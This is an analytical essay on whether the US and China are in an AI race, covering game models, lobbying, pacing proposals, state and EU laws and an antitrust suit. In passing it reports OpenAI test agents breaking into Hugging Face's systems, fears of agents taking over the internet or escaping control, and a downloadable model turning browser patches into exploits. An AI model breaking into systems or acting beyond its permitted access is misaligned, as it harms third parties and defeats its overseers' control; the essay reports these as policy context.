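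Companies in both countries have said explicitly that they aim to build AGI or superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI, and that it was short of advanced chips rather than money. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said much the same about OpenAI that January.

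Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that American talk of a race to superintelligence goes beyond the evidence about China. Cottier and Bye searched China's major data-centre hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Huawei's in Inner Mongolia, which fits this view. A government racing to superintelligence would probably have gathered more of its chips in one place. But China may have too few chips to do so, and the Soviet biological weapons programme showed that a government can hide a large effort for years. The evidence is enough to reject a confident claim that China is racing to superintelligence, but it does not rule out the possibility.

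There is less doubt about a race in military AI. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered the armed forces to integrate AI into various systems, saying that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". His statement is unusually close to the race premise, because he acknowledged the danger and accepted it for the sake of competition. China said in its 2019 defence white paper that war was moving towards "intelligent" warfare, and at the Communist Party's congress in 2022 Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. The two sides still share some interests, and in November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

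The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks adoption matters most in the long run. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that earlier industrial revolutions favoured the countries that spread new general-purpose technologies most widely, even when others had invented more. Germany led the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine-based manufacturing across its economy. Ding has also argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, a weakness that AI Plus seems designed to correct. If Ding is right about adoption, a few months' lead in models matters much less than decades of training engineers and reorganising companies.

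| Contest | Do both governments pursue it? | Is there a finish line? | Does one side's gain hurt the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable model | Yes, mostly through companies | No | Partly, though followers learn from leaders |
| Superintelligence | Companies do, but the governments' aims are unclear | Only if the first system could stop all later ones | Yes, if there is a finish line |
| Military use | Yes | No | Often, but both would lose from an accidental war |
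| Wide adoption | Yes | No | Mostly not, except in export markets |

### Would a lead last?

In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls, Amodei argued that the race is real. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips. If China could get that many chips, both countries would have such AI, and China might direct more of its talent and money to military uses. If it couldn't, the United States and its allies might take a commanding lead. Amodei was unsure how long the lead would last, but thought it might become permanent if AI helped to build better AI.

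Arbel and Tokson reply that a temporary lead is all a country can normally expect. Technical knowledge spreads through published papers, employees who change jobs, distillation and theft. Even a secretive company reveals something when it releases a product. OpenAI didn't explain how o1, its first reasoning model, worked when it released the model in September 2024, but competitors learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a country could win a lasting victory in a military AI race only by using its lead to conquer or permanently disable its rival. They think politicians who want this should say so.

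They are right that the competition has had no finish line so far, but they accept that AI capable of improving itself might create one. They doubt that it would, because research usually brings diminishing returns and limits on hardware, industrial capacity and electricity would slow the improvement. Competitors of the United States might have more of some of these resources. China has plenty of electricity, but estimates from Epoch AI suggest that the United States would have the advantage in chips until at least 2030. If AI systems did most AI research, a country with seven times as many chips could run about seven times as many artificial researchers. A lead that now disappears within months might then grow.

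If automating research made progress ten times faster, a three-month lead would be worth thirty months of progress at the old speed. A follower that automated its own research three months later and moved just as fast would still be only three months behind. But the leader would be far more capable during those months, and the danger depends on what it could do with that advantage.

The writer Dan Wang doubts that reaching superintelligence first would be decisive. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes Wang's view that Chinese laboratories would follow closely if American ones achieved it, just as the United States lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Roggeveen adds that the bomb's history supports both sides, because being first mattered enormously during the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second did much harm in the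 Cold War. So the importance of being first depends on whether AI becomes a weapon even more powerful than the bomb, and on whether the two countries are struggling for survival or only for advantage.

Some critics also question the motives of people who describe the contest as a race. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, an essay for Palladium magazine, Werner (2024) observed that AI companies had moved from promising benefits for all humanity to warning about China. She argued that the warnings helped the companies win government support and avoid unwanted regulation. But a company can profit from a warning that is true, and Werner shared the belief that AI is too powerful to let rivals gain the advantage. She objected that alarm made the competition more dangerous, especially when China was, by her estimate, about a year behind.

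### Do countries pay for their own accidents?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that a country which regulates civilian AI carelessly mostly hurts itself. That would be true even if the countries involved were bitter rivals, but it depends on how much of the damage stays within the careless country.

Suppose lax rules would earn a country's AI industry an extra $10 billion and cause $30 billion of damage. If four-fifths of the damage happened at home, the country would lose $24 billion to gain $10 billion. If only a fifth did, it would lose $6 billion and end up $4 billion better off. In this example, a government that cares only about its own country has a reason to choose lax rules when less than a third of the damage happens there.

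Many AI accidents mainly harm the country where they happen. If a Chinese hospital relies on a faulty diagnostic system, the victims are mostly Chinese patients. Chernobyl likewise did most of its damage in the Soviet Union, but its fallout led Britain to restrict the sale of sheep from some hill farms until 2012. The comparison with nuclear power has limits, because software crosses borders more easily than fallout. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, it harmed a different company from the one testing it, and that company could as easily have been in another country. If an AI system escaped human control altogether, the damage might be worldwide.

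Misuse also crosses borders. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a model anyone in the world can download, turned security fixes that Firefox users had not yet received into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Narayanan and Kapoor treat misuse as a separate problem, so this doesn't refute their argument about accidents. But because some of the harm from misuse falls on foreigners, a government can ignore that part when deciding how strictly to regulate AI.

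Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a government might accept accidents at home to help its industry win globally, but in early 2025 they saw no sign of this. They thought talk of a race was about inventing models, and that neither country was rushing to adopt AI carelessly. China has since set targets for how many people use AI, but setting such targets is not a decision to relax safety rules, so Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about civilian AI still looks mostly right.

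Excluding military AI leaves a larger gap. An army that fears defeat may accept an unreliable system, like the commanders in Hendrycks's example. Arbel and Tokson point out that Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Civilian and military AI also overlap, because armed forces buy models from the same companies that sell chatbots. In 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A government that wants the best AI for its army therefore has a reason to regulate the companies that build it lightly, even if civilian accidents alone would justify strict rules.

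### China as an argument against regulation

American opponents of AI regulation often cite competition with China. Before a Senate hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said that the United States should beat China by innovating faster, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. Industry lobbyists used the same argument for a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, saying that a different law in every state would slow the country down. The Senate nevertheless voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban from a budget bill, and the majority included senators who were worried about China.

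President Trump has not been entirely consistent on AI regulation. He cancelled President Biden's safety reporting requirements soon after taking office in January 2025, and that December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In early November 2026 he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

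The United States has nonetheless continued to regulate AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite 700 AI-related bills in state legislatures in 2024, dozens of which passed. The number of bills is weak evidence of their strength, but later laws apply directly to frontier developers. California has required large ones to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 will require them to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. The federal government has also put other concerns ahead of speed, without a new law from Congress. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

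China also regulates its AI companies. Since 2023, they have had to pass a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. Rules on labelling AI-generated content followed in September 2025, and an amended cybersecurity law that covers AI took effect in January 2026. Many of these rules aim to control information, and a company can satisfy the censors without showing that its model is safe in other ways. The government also left a general AI law out of its legislative plan for 2025, after including one in the previous two years. But Chinese developers have stayed within months of the most advanced American models while following rules that an American company would probably call a serious handicap.

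## Can believing in a race create one?

When American politicians say that China is racing, Chinese officials hear them. A government that expects its rival to race may start racing itself, and the rival may then follow, so the belief can help cause the race. The sociologist Robert Merton named this kind of belief a *self-fulfilling prophecy* in 1948. His example was a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear a rumour that it is failing and withdraw their money.

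In the two-developer game, believing in a race can create one when the danger is 30 per cent whether one developer races or both do, because each then does best by matching the other. A should be careful only if it thinks B is more than 62 per cent likely to be careful. Suppose neither plans to race, and each thinks the other is 80 per cent likely to be careful. Then A's managers read a false report that B has secretly started racing, and their estimate falls to 50 per cent. A now expects about 1.4 from being careful and 1.9 from racing, so it races. B finds out and races too, because it would get −2.3 by staying careful and 0.5 by racing. Both end up with 0.5 instead of 5, and A can cite B's behaviour as proof that the report was true.

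In this example, A was wrong about what B was doing, and B believed nothing false. A mistake about what B thinks can have the same effect. An American official who knows that China isn't racing could still expect it to start soon if the official wrongly believes that Chinese officials think the United States is racing.

None of this applies if A's best choice is the same whatever B does. When the danger is 10 per cent, A does better by racing even if it trusts B completely, so correcting a false report about B would not change A's choice. If a second racer raises the danger from 30 to 60 per cent, A should be careful regardless of what it believes about B.

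People who talk about a race usually make claims about the prize as well as the rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If A came to believe that the prize was worth 25 instead of 10, it would see the stag hunt as a prisoner's dilemma, because it would expect 12.75 from racing against a careful rival and 12.5 from being careful too. Exaggerating the prize may therefore do more lasting damage than exaggerating the rival's plans, because reassuring A about its rival would no longer help.

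### Does one side's racing set off the other's?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested part of this mechanism with 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying the race, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

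The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but found no difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. But in analyses the researchers had not planned in advance, the odds of a player making an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high when the opponent's last move had been unsafe.

Unplanned findings need repeating before anyone relies on them. These players were also reacting to moves they had seen, so the experiment supports the idea that one side's racing sets off the other's, but it does not show whether a rumour would be enough. The researchers' model of the game fits the calculation above fairly well. In their main version, always choosing unsafe development did best when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, while at 60 and 90 per cent the best strategies depended on the opponent's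 last move.

There is much less evidence that American talk of a race has changed Chinese policy. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports a remark that Samm Sacks of the think tank New America heard at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025. The White House had just published its AI Action Plan, and a Chinese participant said the plan's talk of a race made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. This is plausible, but one remark can't show that it has happened.

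### Inevitability as an excuse

A belief in inevitability can also be self-fulfilling without any rival. Sally Wyatt, who studies technology and society, uses the term *justificatory determinism* for claims of inevitability that people make to defend their actions. For example, an employer might tell staff that new software has made redundancies unavoidable, when the company could have shortened everyone's hours instead. The claim shifts responsibility from the employer to the software.

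Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, treats deterministic claims about technology as attempts to close off political debate, and argues that the public accepts them partly because everyday experience seems to support them. Most people first meet a technology as a finished product that everyone around them already uses, and they had no say in the decisions that produced it. If they conclude that nobody could have decided otherwise, they expect government only to help them adapt. This leads to what Dotson calls a vicious circle, in which governments leave the choices to companies and markets, and technology does then develop with little public control.

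One of Dotson's examples is the word "agribusiness", whose American promoters in the mid-twentieth century presented large-scale industrial farming as the next stage of progress. Their language helped shift farm policy towards subsidies for corporations, which made industrial farming more dominant. People now tend to remember technology as the cause of the change. Dotson says the language was only one factor. Cheaper food and powerful farm companies might have produced much the same policy without it.

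People can use competition as an excuse, just as they use technology. Dotson quotes the historian Rosalind Williams, who thought much of what people call technological determinism is really "market determinism". "China will build it anyway" has largely replaced "nobody can stop progress", and it is a better argument because China might actually build it. But it can discourage political action in the same way. The race premise depends on the claim that no agreement or law will change the incentives in time, and if enough people believe that, nobody will try to write one.

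### What talk of a race does to politics

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the risks of describing AI development as a race from the risks of an actual race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worried about corner-cutting on safety and governance and about a greater chance of conflict, and they looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage collaboration. They thought the talk of a race had some basis, since companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced its ambition to lead. *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay from the Washington think tank CNAS, went further and argued that the idea of an AI arms race was itself creating significant new risks.

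Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied who tells such stories to legislators by analysing six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. Most of the 21 witnesses represented the technology industry. They used their accounts of AI's future to argue for some kinds of regulation and to dismiss others as infeasible or even anti-American. The study doesn't show whether this testimony changed senators' votes. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025 against a ban on state AI laws suggests that such arguments don't always work.

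Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, found determinist assumptions well beyond the race debate. They compared texts from three sources: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible; and a research institute concerned with AI's present harms. They argue that all three texts treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy. But this is a loose use of "determinism". Someone who says that a bath will overflow unless somebody turns off the tap is asking people to act, which assumes that they can. Oldenburg and Papyshev also acknowledge that they can't say how such ideas reach policymakers.

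American voters seem to give the race less weight than politicians do, though they still care about it. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 per cent of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of US leadership in AI at six or more out of ten, but the question didn't mention any trade-offs. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 survey that did. Most voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead as a result, and more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it on those terms.

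To find out whether hearing about a race changes people's minds, researchers have to give different people different information, not just survey them. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report, describes an experiment that came close. Some respondents read a short article urging the United States to stay ahead of China. Others read one of two articles warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other quoting Stephen Hawking on using AI for everyone's good. A control group read no article.

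Only the article quoting Musk made much difference. Agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI was 27 per cent lower among respondents who read it. The call to stay ahead of China did little, perhaps because all the respondents, including the control group, had first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. A better test of the race framing would give everyone the same facts about investment, tell only half of them that a race had begun, avoid the word "race" with the other half, and ask both groups what safety rules they wanted.

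### Who gains from the story?

Companies have often cited China when lobbying. According to a New Yorker report recounted by Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited competition as a reason to build data centres and to relax copyright restrictions on training data.

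People have also used the race to justify opposite policies. Officials under President Biden cited it to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world, and David Sacks, while serving as President Trump's AI adviser, said that winning meant having the world run on American technology. People who share a goal can honestly disagree about how to reach it. But since the same premise can support both selling chips and refusing to sell them, people must be choosing between the two based on other beliefs, such as how soon AGI will arrive, and perhaps on commercial interests.

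A speaker's interests are a reason to check a claim, not to reject it. Smoke alarm companies profit from the fear of fire, but the danger is real. Transformer accepts, as do Rendall and colleagues, that some people who warn about China are sincere. Critics of the race have interests too. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a poll commissioned by a coalition of actors, musicians and writers whose jobs AI threatens. The poll found more support for guardrails and copyright protection than for leading China in technology.

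### When the pressure is real

Telling people that a race is only a story can also do harm, for example if only one side believes it. At the 10 per cent level of danger, a developer that stays careful while its rival races gets −0.1 instead of 3.5, and the chance of disaster is still 10 per cent. Governments have made both mistakes, overestimating Soviet missiles and underestimating the Soviet biological weapons programme.

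In a 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for racing while taking the danger of AI seriously. He wrote that a healthy lead would give the United States "room to maneuver", because it could use part of the lead for extra safety work at the most dangerous moment. A country with a rival a week behind would not have time for this. Aschenbrenner later started an investment fund that profits from the AI boom, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

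Rendall and colleagues give better reasons for doubt. The plan requires China not to attack while the United States pulls ahead, and the American government to use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the current government would. The plan also has the problem described at the start of this section, since China can see the United States trying to build a lead and may speed up in response, which would shrink that lead.

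A developer who says "if we stop, others will not" may be right. When Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022, OpenAI still released one. But even if the prediction is right, the developer doesn't necessarily have to continue, because that also depends on how much danger one more racer adds. It also doesn't follow that nobody could stop all the developers together. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" described the pressure on their companies in order to ask for help removing it, and denying that pressure would have weakened their case.

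### Telling an excuse from a constraint

One sign that a rival really constrains an organisation is that the organisation changes its behaviour when the rival does. If a company says it can't spend another month on testing because a competitor is about to launch, it should take the month if the competitor's launch is delayed. By this test, fear of Germany no longer drove the American bomb project once its scientists knew there was no German bomb, because nearly all of them stayed on the project.

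Policy changes are also informative when the rival stays the same. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes how the Trump administration at first appeared to oppose restrictions on AI developers, citing competition with China. After Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release, some officials began to say that some regulation might be prudent. China was still competing, so the competition had apparently left more room for rules than officials had suggested. This doesn't prove that they were insincere before, because in the game models, too, a greater danger can make caution worthwhile against the same rival.

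How much a company would lose by holding back also matters, because a real constraint excuses only what it forces someone to do. Fear of losing a three-month lead might explain why a company refuses to pause for a year, but not why it publishes a safety report three weeks late. The disadvantage is also sometimes temporary. When China began requiring companies to test generative AI models in 2023, some had to wait several months for approval and others left the field, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). China's best models were already far behind American ones, and observers expected the gap to widen, but Chinese companies caught up enough for DeepSeek to alarm American investors in early 2025. They might have caught up sooner without the rules, but the rules did not leave them permanently behind.

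Private records can show whether people believed what they said in public. How hard they tried to find out what the rival was doing can also show this, since someone who truly fears being overtaken has good reason to check.

Perhaps the most useful evidence is how a company responds to a rule that would also bind its rivals. Simpson, the Victorian box-maker, passes this test because he offered to sign any petition for a law. A company that opposes every such rule is harder to believe when it says that only competition stops it from being careful. Altman's position in 2025 was somewhere in between. He told the Senate that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" (hearing transcript, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). An American law would not bind Chinese developers, so a company could sincerely oppose one and still support a treaty. But a company whose closest rivals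 are all American can't use this argument, and any company that does use it is committed to supporting a treaty if one becomes possible.

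## Can AI companies and governments change the terms of competition?

The race premise fails if an agreement or a law changes the incentives in time, and in 2026 people inside the AI companies began asking for one. Employees made the smallest request in their July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi argues for preparing early, because otherwise companies and governments will either fail to coordinate later or have to use much worse methods. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company. The letter later reached 1,324 signatories, according to Willison (2026).

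On 12 September Amodei asked for a slowdown. AI had begun to speed up AI development, and agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, publicly agreed with his proposals the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

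On 30 November Amodei outlined a law to bring the slowdown about. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes most of it, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter commentary on the plan, adds the length of the wait and the thresholds. It has five parts:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
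2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test every frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a model's release, its training or its use inside the company.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company that has trained a much more capable model waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve later models.
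5. A company may not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability unless its safety and security have improved to match.

The power over internal use matters because a company can gain a lead by having a model do research, even if it never sells the model. A law that covered only releases would not affect that part of the race.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. They argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman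 and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei's plan does name a government that could stop such a company.

### How would anyone measure the limit?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a measure a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, …, *p<sub>N</sub>*, its perplexity is

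(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p<sub>N</sub>*)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>.

If a language model gives the three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, and a limit would bar companies from going below a set perplexity without proving that their safeguards work.

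Perplexity is attractive because it gives a single number for any language model, and OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ". Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded on 4 December in a post titled "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier". He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

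The last objection is probably the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company at the limit could therefore keep improving its model without improving its score, much as navies built more cruisers after a treaty limited their battleships. Adding tests of dangerous skills would help, but the companies would have to agree on the tests, and each would have reason to prefer those on which its own models scored low.

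### Too much or too little?

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that a regulator has come to serve the companies it regulates. Established companies sometimes welcome expensive rules because smaller competitors can't afford to comply, and the larger potteries found the Factory Acts easier to obey than the smaller ones did.

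Amodei's plan avoids the crudest form of this because it applies only to companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up with a small model would be exempt. But the rules would begin to apply to a company that was catching up just as it became a threat to the leaders, and a limit on speed tends to preserve the companies' existing order. Amodei also wants tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation, both of which would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Sacks therefore has a point about who would benefit, but that doesn't mean the danger is invented. His point about who benefits also applies at least as well to the arrangement he prefers, in which the companies write their own standards.

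On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company that trains frontier models should monitor them for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, and none of its four layers of oversight limits how fast companies develop AI. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei calls it only "a start", while Sacks credits Trump's leadership for companies "accepting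 responsibility".

Other critics think pacing is not enough. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer paused. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it.

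Supporters of a prohibition argue that if nobody knows how to control superintelligence, building it more slowly would only delay the disaster a little. They can add that a ban would be easier to verify than a limit on the pace of development, because inspectors would only have to detect large training runs, not judge the resulting models' capabilities or safeguards. Amodei replies that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believes it can be built safely. In the September essay he argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, since the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn this from today's models, and that an extra year or two of work on them would greatly reduce the risk.

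The disagreement is therefore largely about whether researchers would learn enough in the extra time. If they probably would, a speed limit may be sufficient, and it is easier to get than a ban. Otherwise only a ban would help, and nearly every country that could build a large data centre would have to agree to it.

### What does the law already require?

Governments did not wait for these proposals. Several had already made rules for the largest developers.

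| Measure | In effect | What must the largest developers do? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and not punish whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, undergo a yearly independent audit |
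| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| US executive order | June 2026 | Nothing compulsory, but the government seeks access to top models up to 30 days before release |

According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the three state laws rely mainly on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million for a company that breaks its own published framework. This addresses one form of cheating, where a company promises to be careful and then secretly isn't. But each company decides what its framework promises and may change it if it publishes the change and the reasons within 30 days. That is why, in February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic could drop its general promise to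 pause. The law may even discourage strict promises, since vague ones are harder to break.

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill in June 2025, which would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. Officials will partly determine how strict the remaining duties are in practice. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

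The European law has more force than California's. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if a developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it. The European Commission can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The European fine would probably deter such a company from skipping a month of tests to bring in $50 million, but California's would not.

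The Act also covers every company that sells in Europe, including American and Chinese ones, so none of them can win European customers by ignoring it. (In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment, but not the duties on the most capable models.) But the Act does not apply to research and development before a model reaches the market, so a developer can use a new model to speed up its own research without meeting most of these duties. Amodei's plan is meant to close this gap.

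### Nineteen days in June

The US government says it opposes regulation, but it has taken the most forceful action against a frontier developer. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not get them back until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The June executive order describes a "voluntary framework" and disclaims any intention to license models, but an October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

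This is strong evidence against the idea that competition has put AI companies beyond government control. Officials didn't need a new law or a treaty. Anthropic complied even though its rivals kept selling their models. The loss didn't ruin the company, which completed the largest initial public offering on record five months later. A government that can do this to one company within a day could do it to every company in its territory.

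It is weaker evidence that the government can make the companies safer. A rule changes what competitors do because they know about it in advance and expect it to apply to their rivals too. In June, officials acted against one company at a time, and in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework for testing models, according to The Information. A developer can't tell from this how much testing would be enough, or whether a careful company would fare better than a careless one.

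Anthropic has since tried to limit this power as well as extend it. In October, Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that the company had shown lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government act against advanced models only when a catastrophe was imminent, such as a major cyberattack or an attack with biological weapons. Critics said the bill let technology firms dictate an acceptable number of deaths. The November plan is broader. It would let the government block any model that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public", but only through a defined procedure that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic had an obvious interest in such a procedure because it had lost its best products for nineteen days, but the public also benefits if officials have to give reasons.

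A government that buys AI can also use the rivalry between companies to punish restraint and to get what one of them refuses to provide. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that OpenAI and Google were soon said to be negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed a letter, titled "We Will Not Be Divided", urging them to resist.

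### May rivals agree to slow down?

Antitrust law can obstruct AI companies that want to agree on precautions without waiting for legislation. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in California. They accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They are seeking an injunction and triple damages.

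Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies entirely on public statements and press reports. Amodei had written in an essay that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's answer as an acceptance. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

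The companies could answer that they agreed only on the general idea of slowing down, and that sharing safety methods doesn't restrain trade. But if they had made a firm agreement on speed, a safety argument might not protect it. In 1978 the US Supreme Court heard a case against an engineers' association whose members refused to bid against each other on price. The association argued that price competition would lead engineers to do cheap and dangerous work, which was in effect the race premise applied to engineering. The court rejected this argument, saying that the Sherman Act doesn't allow a defence based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable.

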